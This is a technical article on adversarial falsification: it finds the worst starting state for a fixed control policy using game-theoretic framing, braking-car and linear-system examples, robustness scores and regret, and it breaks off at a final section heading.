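# Adversarial search for the worst starting state of a fixed control policy

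## The worst starting state as a leader-follower game

A control policy is a rule that maps what a controller observes to the action it takes. Thermostats, aircraft autopilots, walking robots and automatic emergency brakes in cars all follow one. Engineers usually judge a policy by its average performance over many runs, but a policy with a good average can still fail badly from a few starting states. Adversarial search for the worst starting state is a method for finding them. The tester keeps the policy fixed during the test and lets an imagined opponent, the adversary, choose the starting state to make the run go as badly as possible.

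Many autonomous systems are too complex for formal verification, and real-world trials can be too dangerous during development. Corso, Moss and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that testers therefore run the system in simulation and treat it as a black box. One of the tasks in the survey is falsification, the search for disturbances in the environment that make the system fail. The search for the worst starting state is a form of falsification in which the adversary can change only the start. Researchers who work on worst cases often borrow terms from game theory, where a leader commits first and foresees the follower's reply. They do not all give the same player the same role.

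### A car, a policy and a cost

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary queue of traffic. Its state is its distance d from the queue, in metres, and its speed v, in metres per second. The braking software follows a crude policy. It does nothing while the queue is more than 30 metres away, and brakes at 4 metres per second squared once the distance is 30 metres or less. Braking lowers the speed, which changes the next distance, which in turn determines the policy's next action. The system and its policy running together are called the closed loop, and one run of the closed loop from a given start is a rollout. Each rollout is given a score, called the cost, which is higher for worse outcomes. Here the cost is the speed at which the car hits the queue, or zero if it stops in time.

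In symbols, the starting state is x₀, the policy is π and the cost of the rollout is J(x₀, π). At each step t the policy picks the action uₜ = π(xₜ), and the dynamics f produce the next state, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). The cost may add up a penalty over all the steps, or record only how the run ends, as the impact speed does. If chance enters the dynamics, J stands for the average cost over many rollouts from the same start. The tester's problem is then

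maximise J(x₀, π) over all x₀ in X₀, with π fixed,

where X₀ is the admissible set, the starts that the adversary may choose.

For the car, simple arithmetic gives the worst starting state. Braking at 4 metres per second squared over s metres reduces the square of the speed by 8s, where s is the smaller of d₀ and 30. The car stops in time if v₀² is at most 8s, and otherwise hits the queue at √(v₀² − 8s). A car that starts at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), 30 metres away or more, stops with almost 2 metres to spare. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) it hits the queue at 12.6 metres per second even from 60 metres, because the policy doesn't brake until the car is 30 metres away. Tests that mostly sample town speeds would show an excellent average. If X₀ contains distances from 10 to 60 metres and speeds up to 20 metres per second, the adversary chooses 10 metres and 20 metres per second, and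 the impact speed is 17.9 metres per second. The adversary makes this choice regardless of how often real drivers end up in that state. There is no such formula for a neural network that steers a robot with dozens of joints, so the tester has to search for the worst state.

This adversary acts only once, at time zero, as in the setting that Ahuja (2026) studies in *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains*. The closed loop then runs undisturbed. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, describe the opposite arrangement, adaptive stress testing. In its standard form, every run starts from the same state, and the adversary picks a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, at every step.

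### Leaders, followers and ties

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action, and a follower observes it and chooses the reply that suits the follower best. The leader anticipates that reply when choosing the action. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (Petruzziello, Fioravanti and Oliva, 2026) applies the idea to a fleet of drones in which an attacker has hijacked one. The other drones lead by taking up a formation around the hijacked drone, and the attacker, who can see the formation, follows by sending that drone a command.

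Suppose the leader chooses x and the follower replies with y. Let BR(x) be the set of best responses to x, meaning every y that minimizes the follower's cost K(x, y). The leader wants to maximize a payoff L(x, y). The textbook way to solve such a game is backward induction. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of that field, describes this as finding the follower's best response to every action available to the leader, then choosing the leader's action with the best outcome.

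The recipe is incomplete when BR(x) has more than one member, because the leader's payoff then depends on which reply the follower happens to pick. Two conventions complete it:

- optimistic, or strong: maximise over x the largest L(x, y) with y in BR(x);
- pessimistic, or weak: maximise over x the smallest L(x, y) with y in BR(x).

The optimistic and pessimistic conventions agree if every x has a unique best response, as *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) points out. Otherwise, the difference can be large. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small game in which the leader commits to playing the first of two actions with probability p. While p is below one half, the follower prefers one reply and the leader earns 3 + p. Above one half, the follower switches and the leader earns only 1 + p. At exactly one half, the follower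 is indifferent, so the leader earns 3.5 under the optimistic convention and 1.5 under the pessimistic one. Under the pessimistic convention, the leader can get as close to 3.5 as it likes by choosing p just below one half, but no choice of p is optimal.

Ties between the follower's best responses don't matter in a zero-sum game, where the follower minimises the same quantity that the leader maximises. All best responses give the same value of that quantity, so the leader does equally well under any of them. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026) make the same observation for zero-sum games with a single follower in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, which studies a leader who prepares for the least favourable reply. Ties therefore don't matter when the tester maximises J and the controller minimises J, but if the controller minimises something else, the tester has to choose a convention for breaking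 them.

### A fixed policy has no reply to choose

Here the adversary is the leader and commits to x₀, and the car with its braking policy is the follower. The follower observes x₀ and has exactly one reply, the sequence of actions that π produces. BR(x₀) therefore has a single member, so no tie can arise and the two-level problem reduces to maximising J(x₀, π) over x₀. Working out the reply, which is the first step of backward induction, amounts to running the simulator.

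The same thing happens when the labels are reversed. In *Timing-Aware Two-Player Stochastic Games with Self-Triggered Control* (2025), a defender announces a policy in advance and an adversary studies it. The adversary can then treat the defender's behaviour as a known drift in the environment and solve an ordinary optimal control problem. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result. At every step, the attacker may tamper with the environment's state and with the victim policy's observations, actions and rewards. For any fixed victim, the best attack is still the solution of a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker in a random environment. An attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy can compute this attack with a standard planning algorithm, in time polynomial in the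 size of the problem. An attacker who knows neither can learn it by interacting with both.

Much of what makes Stackelberg games interesting therefore doesn't arise here. In Garrido-Merchán's small game, the leader earns 2 if both players move at once and 3.5 with commitment, and the whole gain comes from committing to a random mixture. Randomizing the start gains nothing against a fixed policy, because the expected cost is an average of values of J and cannot exceed the largest of them. Ahuja proves a version of this for adversaries who choose among distributions over a hidden start. Once the opponent's strategy is settled, the adversary can do as well with an extreme point of the permitted set of distributions as with any other, and if the set contains every distribution, its extreme points are the single starts. The leader's gradient is also simpler. Against a learner, the derivative includes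 a term for how the leader's move changes what the learner ends up with, and with a fixed policy that term is zero. The policy's actions still vary with the start, because the policy observes different states, but a rollout already includes that effect.

So the leader-follower frame adds little mathematics to the basic problem, but to use it the tester must state what may react during the test and with what objective. Suppose, for example, that a controller keeps updating its own parameters as it runs. If the tester counts the update rule as part of the policy, the policy is still fixed, its memory belongs to the starting condition (everything settled at time zero), and one maximisation is enough. If the tester instead lets the controller find the best actions from x₀, the follower has a real choice and the problem changes.

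### When the controller re-plans

Model predictive control is the usual example of a follower with choices. At each step the controller solves an optimisation problem over a limited number of future steps, applies the first action of the resulting plan, observes the new state and solves again. In an idealised form, where the controller always finds the actions with the lowest total cost, the adversary's problem becomes

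maximise over x₀ in X₀ the minimum over actions u₀, u₁, … of the cost from x₀.

This need not select the same start as the problem with a fixed policy. Suppose there are three admissible starts.

| Start | Cost under the fixed policy | Lowest cost any controller can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 9 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 3 |

Against the fixed policy, the leader picks C and gets a cost of 10. Against a follower who always finds the best actions, the leader picks B and gets 8, because C would yield only 3. The policy's regret at C is therefore 7, the difference between its cost and the lowest possible cost from that state. B is mostly just a hard place to start, since no controller gets below 8 there. A tester who assumed the best follower and reported B as the policy's worst start would miss the more serious defect at C. It would also be wrong to conclude from the fixed policy's cost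 of 10 that C is a difficult start.

The two problems can have the same solution. Suppose the car's brakes can decelerate it at 8 metres per second squared, twice what the policy uses. Starting 25 metres from the queue at 20 metres per second, the car hits the queue at 14.1 metres per second under the policy, while immediate full braking stops it just as it reaches the queue. Starting 10 metres away at the same speed, it hits the queue at 15.5 metres per second even under full braking. The corner of the admissible set is the worst start for both this policy and the best controller.

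A real model predictive controller seldom achieves the last column of the table. It plans over a short horizon, its internal cost may differ from the tester's J, and with nonlinear dynamics it rarely has time to find the best plan. Sambharya, Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers*, take such controllers as they are and search a set of initial states for the worst one. One kind of controller they study returns a plan that satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the first-order equations that many numerical optimisers are guaranteed to satisfy eventually, whether or not the plan is the best overall. The other kind replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation around the current state and solves that easier problem. In both cases, the equations that define the controller's plan become constraints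 in the search, which merges the two levels into one large maximisation over the start and the plans together.

When several plans from one state satisfy the conditions, the search takes the one that is worst for the controller, so the guarantee covers every control that the controller might return. Sambharya and colleagues call their approach pessimistic, which it is for anyone who wants the controller to do well. When the adversary is the leader, however, this is the optimistic convention, because it breaks ties in the leader's favor. Comparing two papers on this point therefore requires knowing which player leads in each.

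The search is simpler if the solver is deterministic and always returns the same action from the same state. The re-planning controller is then a fixed policy, the solver runs inside the simulator, and the tester needs only the middle column of the table. The tester must still decide how to handle the controller's memory. For example, one version of the linearised controller uses the control it applied one step earlier, which Sambharya and colleagues set to zero at the start of every run.

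A max-min problem with hard constraints can also have a degenerate solution. If the controller must keep the car in its lane, and some admissible start makes that impossible, the inner minimisation has no feasible solution. Its value is then infinite by convention, and the adversary wins by picking that start. The same problem appears with the sign reversed in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022), where the player who picks the initial state can drive the value to minus infinity by making the inner problem infeasible. Sambharya and colleagues avoid infeasibility in their performance tests by assuming that the controller's problem has a solution at every initial state in the set and at every state the closed loop then visits.

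### Who leads

The adversary has been the leader so far, but much of the literature on robust training makes the policy the leader and the adversary the follower. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) do this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*. They argue, against earlier work in which the two players move simultaneously, that developers choose a policy first and then expose it to a range of uncertain environments. McMahan and colleagues also make the victim policy the leader, and they use the weak convention, in which ties among the attacker's best responses are broken against the victim.

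Other researchers let the environment lead. Garrido-Merchán lists curriculum design as a Stackelberg game in which the teacher leads by selecting tasks and the student learns to solve them. The same list includes adversarial training, where the learning agent leads whenever its opponent trains to convergence between the agent's updates. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a binary software input to make either the test car or the other vehicle the leader. In each of these cases, the follower is the player who adapts while the other is held fixed. The modeller chooses these roles based on what they want to study, and the physical system does not determine them.

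It helps to count three moves:

1. A designer chooses the policy π.
2. The adversary chooses the start x₀.
3. The rollout unfolds and produces the cost J(x₀, π).

The designer chooses the policy, the adversary chooses the starting state, and then the rollout runs. Huang and colleagues assign the roles from the first two moves, so the designer leads and the adversary follows. The adversary becomes the leader if a tester looks at the last two moves instead, where it commits to a start and anticipates how the controlled system will respond. When the policy is already fixed, the adversary maximises J(x₀, π) over x₀ under either description.

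The order of the first two moves can matter to the designer. If the designer goes first, they must minimise over π the maximum of J over x₀. If they go second, after seeing the start, the adversary maximises over x₀ the minimum of J over π. Going second is never worse for the designer, because they can tailor the policy to the start. The order makes no difference when the policy observes the start and the designer may use any policy.

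To see why, let V(x₀) be the lowest cost any controller can achieve from x₀. If the adversary goes first, the resulting cost is the largest V(x₀) in the admissible set. A designer who goes first can match this with a single policy that observes the starting state and then acts as the best controller for that state would. This policy achieves V(x₀) from every x₀, so its worst cost is also the largest V(x₀). In the table, this cost is 8 in either order.

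The policy does not need to remember where it began. If rollouts from two different starts reach the same state, they face the same remaining problem, so an action that is best for one is best for the other. This holds for costs that add up over the steps, and for other costs if the state includes whatever history they depend on. Garrido-Merchán expresses the point as a maximisation that decouples across states, and illustrates it with a corridor of three cells. An agent earns a reward of 1 on reaching the right-hand cell, each step succeeds with probability 0.8, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. The best achievable value is 0.976 from the middle cell and 0.857 from the left-hand one. An adversary choosing between the two would start the agent in the left-hand cell, but stepping right is the best policy from both.

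The equality can fail if the designer can choose only from a restricted set of policies. Suppose there are two, P with costs 4, 9 and 10 from A, B and C, and Q with costs 12, 8 and 3. A designer who goes first chooses P, because its worst cost is 10 and Q's is 12. A designer who goes second uses P from A and Q from B or C, so the adversary can force a cost of at most 8. A feedback policy that made the same choices would also keep the cost to 8, but it is not one of the two allowed policies. A policy that cannot observe the start is similarly restricted, since it has to treat starts it cannot tell apart in the same way.

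The order of play can matter in practice when the policy is a neural network. Garrido-Merchán notes that the asymmetry between leader and follower is immaterial in zero-sum games, but that relies on players being free to randomise over their strategies. A designer who trains one network searches over its parameters instead. The objective in those parameters is neither convex for one player nor concave for the other, which Huang and colleagues give as a reason why the two orders of play lead to different values in general. Li and colleagues find the same gap in continuous-time games whose players use open-loop controls, which are plans that do not respond to what the other side does.

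The designer's problem is also computationally much harder than the tester's. McMahan and colleagues show that the best attack on a given policy can be found in polynomial time, but that finding the best defence is NP-hard in general, and even approximating it is NP-hard when the attacker can falsify the victim's observations. Their polynomial bound assumes an explicit, finite description of the environment and the policy. For a robot with continuous states and a neural network in the loop, maximising J over x₀ is usually a nonconvex problem with many local maxima, so a search can stop at one that isn't the worst start.

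## Choosing the admissible starts and the measure of failure

The tester chooses both parts of the maximisation, the admissible set X₀ and the cost J, and changing either one can change the answer completely. In the car example, the worst start was 10 metres from the queue at 20 metres per second because the set allowed nothing closer or faster. If the set included starts as close as 1 metre, the worst start would be there instead. The car would then hit the queue at 19.8 metres per second, and even full braking would only reduce that to 19.6.

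### The admissible set

The easiest set to write down is a box, which gives each coordinate of the state its own range. A ball contains every start within some distance of a nominal one. Other people can reproduce either set exactly, and search algorithms handle both easily. But a box ignores how the coordinates fit together, so it can include a start where every joint angle of a robot arm is within its limits but the forearm passes through the table. A ball can have the same problem, and its distance may also add metres to radians, which makes its shape depend on the units.

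A set that is too wide yields unimportant failures that hide the important ones. The maximum cost cannot fall as the set grows, so a few hopeless starts can determine the result. One remedy is to search several nested sets and report the worst cost in each. For the car, with speeds up to 20 metres per second, moving the near edge of the set from 10 metres to 20 and then 30 lowers the worst impact from 17.9 to 15.5 and then 12.6 metres per second. Moving the edge further out changes nothing, because the policy makes no use of distance beyond 30 metres. This is the policy's real fault, and a tester who searched only the widest set would miss it. The tester should also remove starts that violate the requirement before the policy has acted, such as an aircraft that begins below ground.

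Another option is to admit only starts that could have occurred in training, meaning those in the support of the training distribution. A failure from one of these is hard to excuse, since the policy had the chance to learn from such starts. However, a normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so its support excludes nothing. In practice the tester has to choose a cut-off ε and admit x₀ only if its probability density p(x₀) is at least ε. Road regulators have the same difficulty. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, forbids the system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A conference talk, *What collisions are reasonably foreseeable and preventable?* (2022), treats "foreseeable" as a probability threshold but leaves its exact value open.

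A search that stays close to familiar starts can miss failures, because learned policies often fail on unfamiliar ones. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, tested this in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where a policy controls two cooks who make onion soup. They found that scattering a few objects at random before the game began lowered the scores. Scores fell further when they excluded placements that had often turned up in the policy's own rollouts.

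Wang and Liu use a third kind of admissible set, the states that the system can physically reach. The adversary may change only the surroundings, only at time zero, and only to a state that ordinary play could produce from the standard start. Distance is the number of small changes, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter, and the adversary may make up to three. On one layout, policies trained by playing with copies of themselves scored about 400 from the standard start, 36 from random placements and 5 from placements chosen by the search. Better scores were probably possible from such placements, because such policies scored 196 on that layout under the same kind of attack after Wang and Liu retrained them on altered starts.

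Showing that a starting state is reachable is the best argument that a failure from it could really happen, but the tester has to specify whose actions count. A car that starts at 60 metres and 20 metres per second never reaches 10 metres at that speed under its own policy, because the policy begins to brake at 30 metres. However, a human driver who hands over control at the last moment could leave the car in that state. For most robots nobody can compute the reachable set, so a tester may run the simulator under various other controllers and save the states they pass through. Every saved state is then reachable in the simulator, but the tester misses any reachable states that those controllers didn't visit.

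### Scoring a rollout

A total cost, summed over the steps, is often already available because the designers trained the policy to minimise it, but it can mislead in two ways. A long rollout with mild discomfort at every step can score worse than a short one that ends in a crash. And if the simulator stops at a crash, the policy avoids the cost of the remaining steps, so crashing early may even score well. A terminal penalty for crashing fixes both problems if it is larger than the total cost any uneventful rollout could accumulate.

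A yes/no measure of failure is easier to explain to a regulator or a customer. The score is 1 if the rollout breaks the requirement and 0 otherwise, or the probability of failure if chance is involved. But a score of 0 gives the search no guidance, because a start that led to a near miss gets the same score as one that came nowhere near failing.

The robustness degree keeps the clear boundary between success and failure and adds a margin. To use it, the tester writes the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language that Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe as an extension of ordinary temporal logic to real-valued signals in continuous time. It has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", each with a time window. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers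 for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard rules for turning a requirement into a number:

- a basic condition h(x) ≥ 0 has the value h(x);
- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller of the two values;
- "always" takes the lowest value in the time window;
- "eventually" takes the highest.

A positive result means that the rollout met the requirement, and a negative one means that it did not.

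For the requirement "altitude stays above zero", h is the altitude and the robustness degree is the lowest altitude in the rollout. Suppose a drone dives and recovers, with altitudes of 40, 22, 9, 3, 8 and 15 metres. Its robustness degree is +3. A rollout from another start has altitudes of 40, 20, 5, −2, 1 and 6 metres, so its robustness degree is −2. The second rollout violates the requirement even though the drone is climbing at the end of both. The adversary looks for the start with the lowest robustness degree, so the cost J is the negative of the robustness degree.

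The same calculation works for an upper limit. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues require a car's speed to stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. One rollout peaks at about 119.6 in that window, which gives a robustness degree of +0.42, and another reaches 120.2, which gives −0.21. In the first rollout, the car passes 120 only after the 20 seconds, so it doesn't violate the requirement.

Several details can distort the measure. If the simulator stops the drone at the ground, the altitude never goes below zero and every crash scores the same. If the recorded steps are too far apart, they can miss a brief dip. The "and" rule also compares margins without regard to their units. If a drone is 3 metres above the ground and 5 metres per second below its speed limit, the altitude margin is the smaller number. With altitude in feet, that margin becomes 9.8, and the speed margin is now smaller.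 Dividing each margin by a typical or tolerable value first removes this dependence on units. Even then, robustness measures distance from a boundary, which may have little to do with harm. A drone that touches the ground gently may have the same lowest altitude as one that hits it at full speed.

### Favouring plausible starts

With a hard boundary on the admissible set, a start just inside counts fully and one just outside doesn't count at all. A likelihood penalty is more gradual because it lowers the adversary's score for choosing an unusual start. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* describes two ways to do this. One ranks failures by how probable they are and everything else by how close it came to failing. The other adds λ times the probability to the ordinary score. The weighted sum may be easier to optimise, but someone has to choose λ, and there is no natural way to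 weigh impact speed against probability.

Adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely failure, uses the ranking approach. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) gives the reward explicitly, with a log-probability for each disturbance and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. For an adversary who acts only at time zero, the same idea gives the score

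log p(x₀) if the rollout fails, and −α − β·D(x₀) if it does not,

where D(x₀) is how far the rollout stayed from failure, and α and β are positive constants. The constant α has to be large enough that −α lies below log p(x₀) for every admissible start. Then, as *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) explains for the full version, an unlikely failure always beats a likely success, and among failures the likelier one wins.

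This ranking tends to favour mild failures. Suppose the car always first sees the queue at 60 metres, and its speed at that moment is normally distributed, with a mean of 14 metres per second and a standard deviation of 3. The policy fails at any speed above 15.5, so the most likely failure is just above that, where the car barely touches the queue. If the tester counts only impacts of at least 10 metres per second as failures, the most likely failure is at a starting speed of 18.4, about one and a half standard deviations above the mean. A likelihood penalty therefore works best when only serious impacts count as failures.

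Another weakness is that data for estimating p are scarcest for the rare starts where the penalty matters most. For continuous states, the point of highest density also depends on the choice of coordinates, so describing the car by its kinetic energy instead of its speed could change which failure counts as most likely. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) objects that falsification tends to settle on a single failure, either the most likely or the most severe, and leaves the rest unexplored.

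### Cost and regret can pick opposite starts

All these measures score the outcome, whether or not it was avoidable. Regret counts only the avoidable part by subtracting the lowest achievable cost. A small example shows how much this can matter. The state has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. At each step, x₁ shrinks to 0.9 of its value whatever the controller does, and x₂ becomes x₂ + u. The policy chooses u = −0.5·x₂, which halves x₂. The cost is the sum of x₁² + x₂² over all steps, including time zero, and the admissible starts are the points on the unit circle.

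The squares of x₁ form a geometric series with ratio 0.81, which adds up to x₁²/(1 − 0.81), or 5.26·x₁². The squares of x₂ have ratio 0.25 and add up to 1.33·x₂². The policy's cost is therefore 5.26·x₁² + 1.33·x₂². The best controller sets u = −x₂, which removes x₂ in one step, so its cost is 5.26·x₁² + x₂². The regret is the difference, 0.33·x₂².

| Start (x₁, x₂) | Policy's cost | Lowest possible cost | Regret |
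|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5.26 | 5.26 | 0 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 3.30 | 3.13 | 0.17 |
| (0, 1) | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Cost and regret rank the starts on the circle in exactly opposite orders. The cost is highest at (1, 0), where the policy is already optimal, so a designer would gain nothing by retraining it on that start. The regret is highest at (0, 1), where the cost is lowest.

Huang and colleagues use a formula that covers both measures. In terms of costs, their adversary maximises α times the policy's cost minus (1 − α) times the lowest possible cost. With α = 1 this is the plain cost, with α = 0.5 it is half the regret, and with α = 0 the adversary looks for the easiest start. A value between 0.5 and 1 need not give a compromise between regret and cost. In the example, the chosen start switches from (0, 1) to (1, 0) at α = 0.52, so almost all of that range gives the same start as cost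 alone.

For the car, the start with the worst cost also differs from the start with the highest regret, though less starkly. The cost is worst when the car starts 10 metres from the queue at 20 metres per second, but the regret there is only 2.4. The regret is highest, at 14.1, when the car starts 25 metres away at the same speed, where full braking would just avoid the queue.

A start is unwinnable if no controller can avoid failure from it. With a yes/no score, regret is 1 at winnable starts where a deterministic policy fails and 0 everywhere else, so maximising regret is the same as removing the unwinnable starts and searching the rest for failures. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) show in *No Regrets* that this removal matters when the search supplies training cases. They trained a simulated robot to navigate among obstacles, choosing the layouts on which it failed most often.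 This worked well when every layout had a path to the goal, but when the pool also included impossible layouts, the method favoured those and performed poorly.

Rutherford and colleagues keep the same restriction when they test a finished policy. They draw 10,000 random solvable layouts, run the policy ten times on each, and select the few per cent with the lowest success rates. Bad luck in those runs will have put some layouts in this group, so they run the policy on the group again and report its average success in the new runs. This measure is less extreme than the single worst start, and one odd layout can't decide the result. It does require a test for solvability, which is easy for a maze, where a path either exists or doesn't, and for the car, which can stop if its distance is at least v²/16, but much harder for a walking robot that is already falling.

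### Estimating regret without the best controller

The lowest possible cost is usually unknown, so the tester can substitute the cost of another controller from the same start. Since no reference controller can beat the best one, the policy's cost minus the reference's cost is never more than the true regret. With several references, the tester can use whichever has the lowest cost at each start. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, do this for a football-playing policy with 51 references (48 versions saved earlier in its training and three scripted bots). A reference that is poor overall is still useful if it does better than the policy from some starts.

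A weak reference can still distort the result badly. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the reference applies u = −0.2·x₂, which is more sluggish than the policy. Its cost is 5.26·x₁² + 2.78·x₂², so the estimated regret is −1.44·x₂². The largest estimate is now 0, at (1, 0), and the start with the highest true regret has the lowest estimate. The tester would conclude that the policy has no weakness. Samvelyan and colleagues also got slightly negative estimates on random starts because their policy was stronger than all the references. A directed search still found starts where the references won, and the estimates rose with later, stronger versions as references.

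Chance introduces an error in the opposite direction. Samvelyan and colleagues average four runs for each pair of start and reference. A search that picks the highest of many such averages partly selects for luck, so the estimate can exceed the true regret. Fresh runs on the selected starts correct for this. A reference can also be too strong. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) points out that a policy can be the best possible given what it observes and still have high regret. If the reference observes something the policy cannot, part of the estimated regret is due to the policy's missing information.

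Sometimes a tester wants to compare a controller with an imperfect one. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) has a differential version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. A company replacing an old collision-avoidance system can use it to find where the new one is worse, whether or not the old one was good.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes two ways to estimate regret when selecting training cases. Both take less computation and need no separate controller. Maximum Monte Carlo takes the best result seen so far on a given start and subtracts the future reward predicted by the policy's learned value function. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which rollouts went better than predicted and ignores the steps that went worse. Rutherford and colleagues checked both on 2,500 layouts spread evenly across success rates. Maximum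 Monte Carlo correlated slightly with success rate, and positive value loss often gave high scores to layouts the policy had already mastered.

These estimates are even less suitable for testing a fixed policy. If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, every rollout from a given start is identical, so Maximum Monte Carlo measures little more than errors in the value function. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose a better-founded score, Maximised Negative Advantage. At each step of a rollout, they add the reward collected so far to the predicted reward for the rest. If the environment is deterministic and the predictions are accurate, the best possible controller can achieve at least the highest of these sums. The highest sum minus the prediction at the start is therefore a lower bound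 on regret. If the policy is also deterministic, all the sums are equal and the bound is zero.

Mead and colleagues also set the score to zero for any layout that the policy has never solved, because value functions can overestimate and give impossible layouts a high score. This rule makes sense in training, but in a test it would exclude the most important starts to find, those that the policy always loses and another controller would win.

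### Reference drivers in regulation

Regulators have to estimate regret too. The word "preventable", applied to collisions in Regulation 157, implies a comparison with some other driver, and an annex describes two computer models of a competent and careful driver. The wider UN rules for automated driving reported by UN News (2026) also require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's.

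Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested the two models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in. They replaced the human driver's braking with each model's. One model typically braked half a second later than the human, and it crashed in three of the 34 cases where it reacted. It responds a fixed 1.15 seconds after the other car is 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, however quickly that car is moving sideways. The other model typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the human and never crashed, but it sometimes reacted to small sideways movements that a person would ignore.

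An automated car that crashed in those three cases would have no regret compared with the late model, even though ordinary drivers had avoided all three collisions. With the early model, a crash may count as preventable when no human could have prevented it, which is too strict for a regulator who wants a human standard. Even the early model may be too lenient for a tester who wants to know what was physically possible. An idealised controller that reacts instantly and brakes as hard as the tyres allow is more useful for that purpose. No real controller can do better, so it gives an upper limit on regret to set beside the lower limit from ordinary references.

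### The case for absolute cost

Regret is useful to a designer who wants to know where a better policy would help. But a car that hits the people in the queue at 17.9 metres per second hurts them just as badly if no controller could have stopped it. A search by regret would pass over that start, yet someone deciding whether the car should be on the road at all needs to know about it, and can respond with stronger brakes, a lower speed limit or sensors that see further. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* recognises that severity still matters in such cases, and in its scheme an automated system that cannot avoid a collision can still make it less severe.

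Regret also depends on which moment counts as time zero. Suppose the car begins 60 metres from the queue at 20 metres per second. The policy waits until 30 metres to brake, passes the 10-metre mark at 15.5 metres per second and hits the queue at 12.6. Full braking from the beginning would have stopped the car with 35 metres to spare, so the regret is 12.6. If time zero is instead the moment the car passes the 10-metre mark, the impact is still 12.6, but even full braking from there would leave an impact of 8.9. The regret falls to 3.7 and the start counts as unwinnable, although the policy's own late braking led to it. A tester who excludes unwinnable starts should therefore check whether the policy can drive the system into them, and if it can, move time zero back to before the mistake.

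## Searching with a model and gradients

A tester who has the equations of the system and the policy can calculate which way to move the starting state to raise the cost. The tester can solve for the worst starting state directly in the special case where the dynamics are linear, the policy's action is a linear function of the state, and the cost is a sum of squares.

### A case with an exact answer

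If the dynamics are xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ and the policy is uₜ = Kxₜ, the closed loop is xₜ₊₁ = Mxₜ with M = A + BK. The state after t steps is Mᵗx₀. Adding up the squared length of the state over all steps gives

J = x₀ᵀPx₀, where P = I + MᵀM + (M²)ᵀM² + …

Every term after the first begins with Mᵀ and ends with M. Factoring these out leaves the original series, so P = I + MᵀPM. The series converges if the loop is stable, meaning that every eigenvalue of M has magnitude less than 1.

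Take M = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]]. The first coordinate might be a robot's distance off course and the second its sideways speed. At each step both halve, but the speed also adds twice its value to the distance. Writing P = [[a, b], [b, c]] turns the matrix equation into three ordinary ones: a = 1 + 0.25a, b = a + 0.25b and c = 1 + 4a + 2b + 0.25c. Their solution is

P = [[1.333, 1.778], [1.778, 13.185]].

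An eigenvector of P is a direction that P stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the stretch factor. P is symmetric, so its eigenvectors are at right angles, and the cost of any start on the unit circle is a weighted average of the two eigenvalues. The worst start is therefore the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue. Here it is about (0.145, 0.989), with a cost of 13.45. The opposite point, (−0.145, −0.989), has the same cost. The lowest cost on the circle is 1.07, and the average is 7.26.

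A disturbance can grow before it decays, even though both eigenvalues of M are 0.5, which suggests halving at each step. From the worst start, the length of the state goes from 1 to 2.11, then 2.03, 1.51, 1.00 and 0.62. After k steps, the first coordinate contains 4k/2ᵏ times the initial second coordinate. This multiple is 2 after each of the first two steps, then shrinks because 2ᵏ grows faster than k.

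This is transient growth. As *Data-Driven Transient Growth Analysis* (2025) explains for fluid flows, eigenvalues determine the long-run rate of decay, but the decay need not be steady. Growth is possible when the eigenvectors of M are not at right angles. *Krylov methods for large-scale dynamical systems* (2023) describes this growth as interference between nearly parallel eigenvectors, which can amplify a disturbance by several orders of magnitude. This M is an extreme case, with too few independent eigenvectors to span the space. A designer who checked only the eigenvalues would approve this loop, although it breaks any requirement that the state's length stay below 2.

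If the tester cares about the state's length at step k, the worst start is the first right singular vector of Mᵏ, the direction that Mᵏ stretches most. For k = 1 it is (0.23, 0.97), close to the start with the highest total cost. *Efficient Computation of Power System Maximum Transient Linear Growth* (2023) applies the same calculation to a linear model of an electricity grid.

### Climbing to the worst start

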